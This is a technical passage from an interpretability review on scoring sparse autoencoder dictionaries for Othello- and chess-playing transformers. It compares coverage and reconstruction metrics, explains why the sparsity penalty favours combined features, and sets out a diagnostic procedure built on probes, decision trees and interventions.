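The 2024 results for p-annealing and dictionary size held on both chess and Othello. Later studies used one game each. Those of Matryoshka SAEs and MoE-X used chess, and the comparison of eight SAEs matched on sparsity used Othello. The rankings in these later studies may depend on the game, especially for methods that reduce shrinkage, because shrinkage differs so much between the two games.

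The two metrics agree on large differences but often disagree on small ones. Across Yang and colleagues' nine networks, the rank correlation between coverage and reconstruction is 0.83, and the top three are the same on both. PEER, however, is fourth on coverage but seventh on reconstruction. MoE-X trained from random weights scores higher than the longer-trained ordinary network on coverage but lower on reconstruction, so a researcher who reports only one metric could conclude that either network is better.

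Stability across seeds has been studied least. Karvonen and colleagues list their training settings in detail but don't list seeds, and Yang and colleagues give one score per network with no range. Cao and colleagues merged dictionaries that differed only in seed when choosing their configurations, but didn't publish how much the scores varied. Their confidence intervals come from resampling games, so they don't include variation between training runs.

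Large gaps, such as the one between 0.464 and 0.938, are unlikely to come from the seed alone. But MoE-X and Switch differ in coverage by only 0.004, and no published result shows that this difference would hold in a second training run. Training three to five copies of each SAE would settle most such cases, and each copy takes much less than a day to train on a single GPU and minutes to score.

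## Diagnosing a low score: a poor dictionary or the wrong list of properties

Even the best Othello dictionaries fall well short of a linear probe on coverage, and a ranking of training methods doesn't explain why. The SAE may have missed features that the network has, or researchers may be looking for features that the network doesn't have. Debate over these explanations began in early 2024, when an experiment found SAE features for only nine of 180 board properties. Later work on what Othello-GPT's neurons compute has settled part of the question.

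### Nine properties out of 180

The experimenter trained a network with Othello-GPT's architecture on 640,000 random games, far fewer than the original 20 million. There are 192 properties, including whether each square is empty. Linear probes after layer 6 detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9, so a linear classifier could read those 180 from the same activations. The other twelve belong to the four centre squares, which start occupied, so they are never empty.

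The SAE had 1,024 features, with an average of 122 active, and left 17% of the variance unexplained. A property counted as found if any single feature detected it with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine properties found were empty squares, which are easy to detect because the network only has to check whether a move has appeared in the transcript. The best feature for a disc's owner reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs never flip. Away from the corners, the best was 0.83. Later scoring leaves out empty squares, and the SAE found none of the remaining 120 properties.

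The set-up probably caused some of this. The network predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, the SAE's encoder and decoder shared one set of weights, and the SAE was trained on about 21 million activations, compared with 300 million in the later work by Karvonen and colleagues. Using separate weights and earlier layers raised the count from nine to 33. The network's errors were probably not the main cause, because another group got very similar results at layer 6 of Li and colleagues' much more accurate network.

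The number of detectors varied widely by layer. Layers 2 and 3 gave the most, up to 30 at layer 3, even though probes read the board more accurately at later layers. If the SAE were simply bad at finding squares, it should still have found the most at those later layers.

The success criterion also rejects some features that are never wrong. Suppose a feature is active in a share r of the positions where a property is true, and never when it is false. Its active positions rank above every negative example, and the rest tie with them, so

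AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

An AUROC above 0.9 therefore requires r to be above 0.8. A feature that detects "D4 is theirs" only when C4 is also theirs might be active in half of the positions where D4 is theirs. Its AUROC would then be 0.75, which counts as a failure, but board reconstruction would still use the feature because its precision is perfect.

### Three explanations and their predictions

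Readers of the result suggested two explanations other than a badly trained SAE. The sparsity penalty might favour combinations of squares even when the network stores each square separately. Or the network itself might use legal moves and local patterns, in which case individual squares were the wrong properties to search for.

| Explanation | Probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | What should help |
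|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE missed features that exist | high | low | low | better training |
| The penalty favours combinations | high | low | high | a different penalty |
| The network uses patterns | high | low | high, at least for discs in a pattern | a different list |

If the probe's score is low too, none of these explanations is needed, because the network may not represent the property at all.

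Later results fit the last two rows better. The best SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed the Othello board with an F1 of 0.95, but their coverage was only 0.52, or 0.78 if the suspected cap applies. The dictionary therefore contained most of the information about the board, spread over features that each detect a square only some of the time.

The gap between the two scores doesn't show whether the network or the SAE created the combinations. To find out, researchers have to look at how the SAE's penalty works and at what the network computes.

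### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Suppose the network stores two properties, A and B, along perpendicular unit vectors a and b. When both are true, the activation is a + b. An SAE with one feature for each property needs two active features, each with an activation of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. An SAE with a feature for "A and B" can point it along a + b. This vector has length √2, so that feature alone reconstructs the input perfectly with an activation of √2, and the penalty drops to about 1.41.

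If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, the average penalties are

- separate features: 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.00
- features for "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A": 0.25 × 1.41 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85

The network stores A and B separately, but using features for their combinations reduces the penalty by 15% and requires one extra feature. Each of the two features that involve A has perfect precision for A but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and its AUROC is 0.75. Together, the two features recover A perfectly. This small example has low coverage and perfect reconstruction, like the real dictionaries.

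Dictionary size limits this effect, since the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of squares and an SAE has room for only those that come up often. Othello has many frequent combinations, because each flip leaves a line of discs in one colour. In the 2024 experiment, one feature was active when F2 to F6 were all white, and less strongly active when E2 to E6 were all white.

Two results from the comparison of training methods suggest that the penalty isn't the main cause of low coverage. First, p-annealing raised coverage even though it strengthens the incentive to combine features. At p = 0.2, the penalty for a combined feature with an activation of 1.41 falls to 1.07, while the penalty for two separate features stays at 2. Second, larger dictionaries had higher coverage even though they have more room for combinations. Neither result is decisive, because p-annealing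 also reduces shrinkage, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each property.

### What the network computes

A program can track an Othello board by updating it after every move, but a transformer can't do this in a single pass. At each new move, a layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier moves, but not the finished boards from the top of the network. Othello-GPT has eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the board without replaying the whole game in sequence.

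Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably uses a large collection of local rules, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one of these rules, which a single neuron in layer 1 (counting from zero) carries out. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards reading B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

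Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each playable square. The 2024 work found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for one move, with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns.

Switching off the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the final layer raised the probability by 15%, so neurons there seem to make legal moves less likely, perhaps to keep the probabilities even. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number. A dictionary gets no credit for features like these when it is scored against a list of 128 disc properties.

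### Turning neurons into rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by training a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from 320 yes-or-no facts: the 192 square states, the square just played (64), and the squares just flipped (64). They limited each tree to four questions in a row and trained the trees on 6,000 games. Each path to a high activation gives a list of conditions joined by "and", and joining the paths with "or" gives a readable rule for the neuron.

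In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Layer 5 is the sixth layer, counting from zero, and is where Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs. The trees did better than sparse linear regression and an older rule-learning program. The 70% threshold is fairly generous, since it can leave almost a third of a neuron's variance unexplained. But when Singh and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons with their trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activations reduced accuracy sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

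They then tested individual rules. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern. They then measured the effect on boards with only that pattern and on control boards with only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares: pattern | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: pattern | 48 outer squares: control |
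|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract describes the effect as about five to ten times stronger than in the control. That fits the last two rows for the 48 outer squares, but over all 60 squares the ratio for large falls is only three to four, and the average fall is less than twice as large as in the control. The neurons clearly affect the moves their rules describe. But in about two thirds of cases or more, the move keeps over a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that it is legal.

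Trees with four questions can't fully capture a rule with five conditions, and a tree for one neuron can't show a computation that several neurons share. Singh and colleagues also point to work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their rules don't describe.

### Squares and patterns together

A network can have pattern neurons and still represent individual squares. Patterns for legal moves alone can't account for the reconstruction score of 0.95, because many discs take no part in any legal move at a given moment, and the SAEs recovered nearly all of those discs.

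Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a second copy of the board. For each square, they removed the two directions that a probe uses from the activations after layer 5, then trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They interpret this as chance level and as evidence that the representation is unique. But always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time, so 33% is suspiciously low, and the new probe may not have trained properly. If the result holds, each square has its own small set of directions. That would support the idea that the SAE splits squares that the network stores whole, because information spread over many patterns should partly survive the removal of two directions.

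He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide evidence on where each kind of feature arises. They used a smaller Othello network, with six layers and a width of 128, and trained an SAE on the output of every attention layer and every MLP rather than on the residual stream. This shows what each component adds, while an SAE on the residual stream captures everything accumulated up to that point.

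| Component (layers count from zero) | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | the latest move, sometimes with the direction of a flip |
| Attention in layer 1 to MLP in layer 4 | squares that are mine or theirs |
| Attention in layer 5 | empty squares |
| MLP in layer 5 | legal moves |

This order helps explain why the 2024 experiment found the most square detectors in middle layers. Probes can still read the state of the squares in later layers, but an SAE there also has to describe legal moves with a limited number of active features.

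He and colleagues say that their dictionaries found all the types of feature known from probing. That is a weaker result than finding a feature for every square, because one feature for one empty square counts as finding that type. They don't report how many of the individual properties had a feature.

### Tracing a combined feature to its sources

He and colleagues could trace a feature back to earlier features that contributed to its activation, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Attention outputs are sums over earlier positions, so each earlier feature's contribution is a simple product if the attention weights are held fixed.

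MLPs are harder to trace because they are non-linear. A neuron with input u outputs u × σ(u), where σ(u) works like a gate. He and colleagues hold the gate at its actual value, which makes the rest linear. If an earlier feature has activation c and direction d, its approximate contribution to a later feature is

w · W_out[(W_in c d) × σ(W_in x)]

Here x is the full input to the MLP, W_in and W_out are its weights, w is the later feature's row of encoder weights, and the multiplication by σ is done separately for each neuron. As a check, they compared this formula with removing each earlier feature and recomputing the MLP. They used both methods to list the five main contributors to each of 180 features. The average overlap between the two lists was 0.68 (shared entries divided by distinct entries across both lists), about the same as for two lists with four entries in common.

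One feature that they traced in layer 2 describes six squares at once. At move 8, with White as "mine", it combined information from three points in the game:

- At move 6, also White's, one square was "mine". An attention head copied this unchanged.
- At move 7, three squares were "mine" for Black. Another head brought them in as "theirs".
- At move 8, the MLP in layer 1 had already worked out that a disc had flipped, so that disc and a neighbour were "mine".

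The flip came from features for three successive moves on one line. The MLP acted as an AND gate, active when the line had a black disc between two white ones.

The six-square feature would get little coverage for any one of its squares, but the trace shows that it carries information about all six. The trace doesn't prove that the network treats the six squares as a unit, since this dictionary also came from training with a sparsity constraint. The feature's three main contributors accounted for only a small part of its activation, though most of the others had similar meanings. Each position had about 1,000 active features across the dictionaries, which is a lot for a network of width 128. He and colleagues describe their dictionary training as sub-optimal and don't claim that their examples explain the whole network.

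### Whether SAEs find combinations that probes miss

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) claims that SAEs give more robust and better separated features than linear probes, especially for combined properties. Its evidence is mainly two sets of board maps, which measure different things.

The SAE maps came from SAEs trained with ten random seeds. They show how often each square appeared among the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square. The probe maps show, for each square, how many MLP neurons had weights with a cosine similarity above 0.2 to the probe's "mine" direction. The SAE maps had clearer patterns, such as corners and edges in layer 1, but the probe maps describe how neurons line up with a probe, not how well the probe works. A fair comparison would score both methods in the same way on the same properties.

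The SAE maps also can't show that the features are combinations, because Du and colleagues selected the features for detecting single squares. Researchers could also look for a combination by training a linear probe on a label such as "C4 and D4 are both theirs". The SAE's advantage is that nobody has to think of the combination first.

They also report features for stable discs, which can't be flipped for the rest of the game. The program that labelled the discs counted every occupied corner as stable, and then every edge disc next to a stable disc. The second rule mislabels some discs. If White holds A1, Black holds B1 and C1 is empty, White can play C1 and flip B1, yet the program labels B1 as stable.

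A feature that only detects a filled corner would look like a stability feature under this rule. One of Du and colleagues' best features had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner, and 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the next four squares along the edge. A corner detector should produce this pattern, since an edge disc can be labelled stable only after a corner has filled. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may reflect corners and edges instead of stability, and they leave causal tests to later work. Matching a feature to a property on the list therefore doesn't rule out a simpler explanation.

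### Testing whether the list is too short

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to distinguish two causes of a low score, a list of properties that is too short and a weak method of matching features to the list. He trained a six-layer network on Othello with a 6×6 board. For each layer, he then trained two sparse dictionaries, an SAE on the residual stream and a *transcoder* that predicts the MLP's output from its input. With the dictionaries' outputs in place of the originals, legal-move accuracy was between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the untouched network.

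He then fitted a decision tree to each feature, using a list of yes-or-no facts about the game. The share of features that a tree matched with an F1 above 0.99 fell with depth:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 58.1% | 1.8% |
| SAE features | 35.8% | 6.8% |

To find out why some features lacked a good description, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine many trees. If a forest predicts a feature well but a single tree doesn't, the facts are on the list but the rule is complicated. If both fail, the list probably lacks a fact that the feature depends on. A single tree was enough for over 70% of features, while the list lacked adequate facts for 13% to 20%. The standard for "enough" must be lower than an F1 of 0.99, given the low shares in layer 5.

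Zhang argues that the dictionaries' high accuracy rules out insufficient training, so any features that remain unexplained must reflect the network's own representations. That goes too far, because in the example with A and B, an SAE that reconstructed the input perfectly still divided it into units that the network didn't use. Zhang also attributes the lower scores of Singh and colleagues to their use of raw neurons, which can mix several meanings. But variance explained isn't comparable with F1, and the 610 pattern neurons had exceeded an F1 of 0.99 without an SAE.

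### A diagnostic procedure for one square

Researchers can combine these methods to investigate a low score. In an example with invented scores, suppose the property is "F4 is mine" and the best single feature has an F1 of only 0.55.

1. **Probe the property.** Train a linear probe on the raw activations, then test whether a probe can also read F4 from the SAE's reconstructions. Scores of 0.98 and 0.96 would mean that the information is there and survives the SAE. If the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.70, the dictionary would be at fault. If both were low, try other labels and a non-linear probe before blaming the SAE.

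2. **Test pairs and small groups of features.** Predict that F4 is mine whenever any feature in the group is active. Choose the group on one set of games and score it on another. If the best pair reaches 0.70 and the best ten features reach 0.93, F4 is spread over a few features. If the task takes hundreds, they may have little to do with F4, because a classifier with enough inputs can recover a square from almost any accurate rewriting of the activation.

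3. **Inspect strong features that match nothing on the list.** Fit a decision tree and a random forest to each one, using the latest move and recent flips as well as the squares. Suppose one of the ten features is active when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine. Othello-GPT has a neuron in layer 5 that responds strongly to this pattern and marks F2 as a legal move.

4. **Extend the list and rescore.** Add the 1,036 legal-move patterns. If the feature has an F1 of 0.97 for its pattern, the original list was missing a property that the dictionary had found. Adding properties after looking at the features makes some matches certain, so the new list needs a test on an SAE trained with a different seed. Report the two lists separately, because patterns are rarer than squares and have much lower always-on scores.

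5. **Intervene.** Find a board where F4 supports two legal moves in different directions. In the fragment below, M is mine, T is theirs, and asterisks mark the two moves that depend on F4.

```
     C  D  E  F
2    .  .  .  *
3    .  .  .  T
4    *  T  T  M
```

The test uses a position where no other line makes F2 or C4 legal. It subtracts the feature's contribution from the residual stream and compares the probabilities of the two moves before and after. If only F2 becomes less likely, the network uses the feature as a pattern for F2, and the list of squares was wrong for this feature. If both become less likely, the network uses the feature as information about F4, so the SAE probably created the combination. If neither changes, the network may have other copies of the information, and the test must cover several similar features or layers at once.

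Changing F4 in a layer after the network has computed the legal moves may no longer affect them, even if a probe can still read the square there. It is therefore better to run the last test on a middle layer as well as on the layer where the SAE got its low score.

### A high score can mislead too

A researcher could build a dictionary from linear probes, with one feature for each of the 128 disc properties. Its coverage would be close to the probes' score of 0.99 because the researcher built it from that list of properties. But it would not show whether the network works with single squares, patterns or both.

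A dictionary that found the network's own patterns could do much worse. Suppose the pattern with F2, F3 and F4 occurs in 5% of positions, and F4 is mine in 27%. A perfect detector of the pattern has an F1 for "F4 is mine" of

2 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.27) = 0.31

A feature that is always on carries no information, yet its coverage score would be about 0.42, higher than that of a feature the network uses. The choice of list can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

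The chess features for check scored too high because they mostly detect the "+" in the notation. Features that score well therefore also need an intervention test, on positions where the listed property and the simpler explanation predict different moves.
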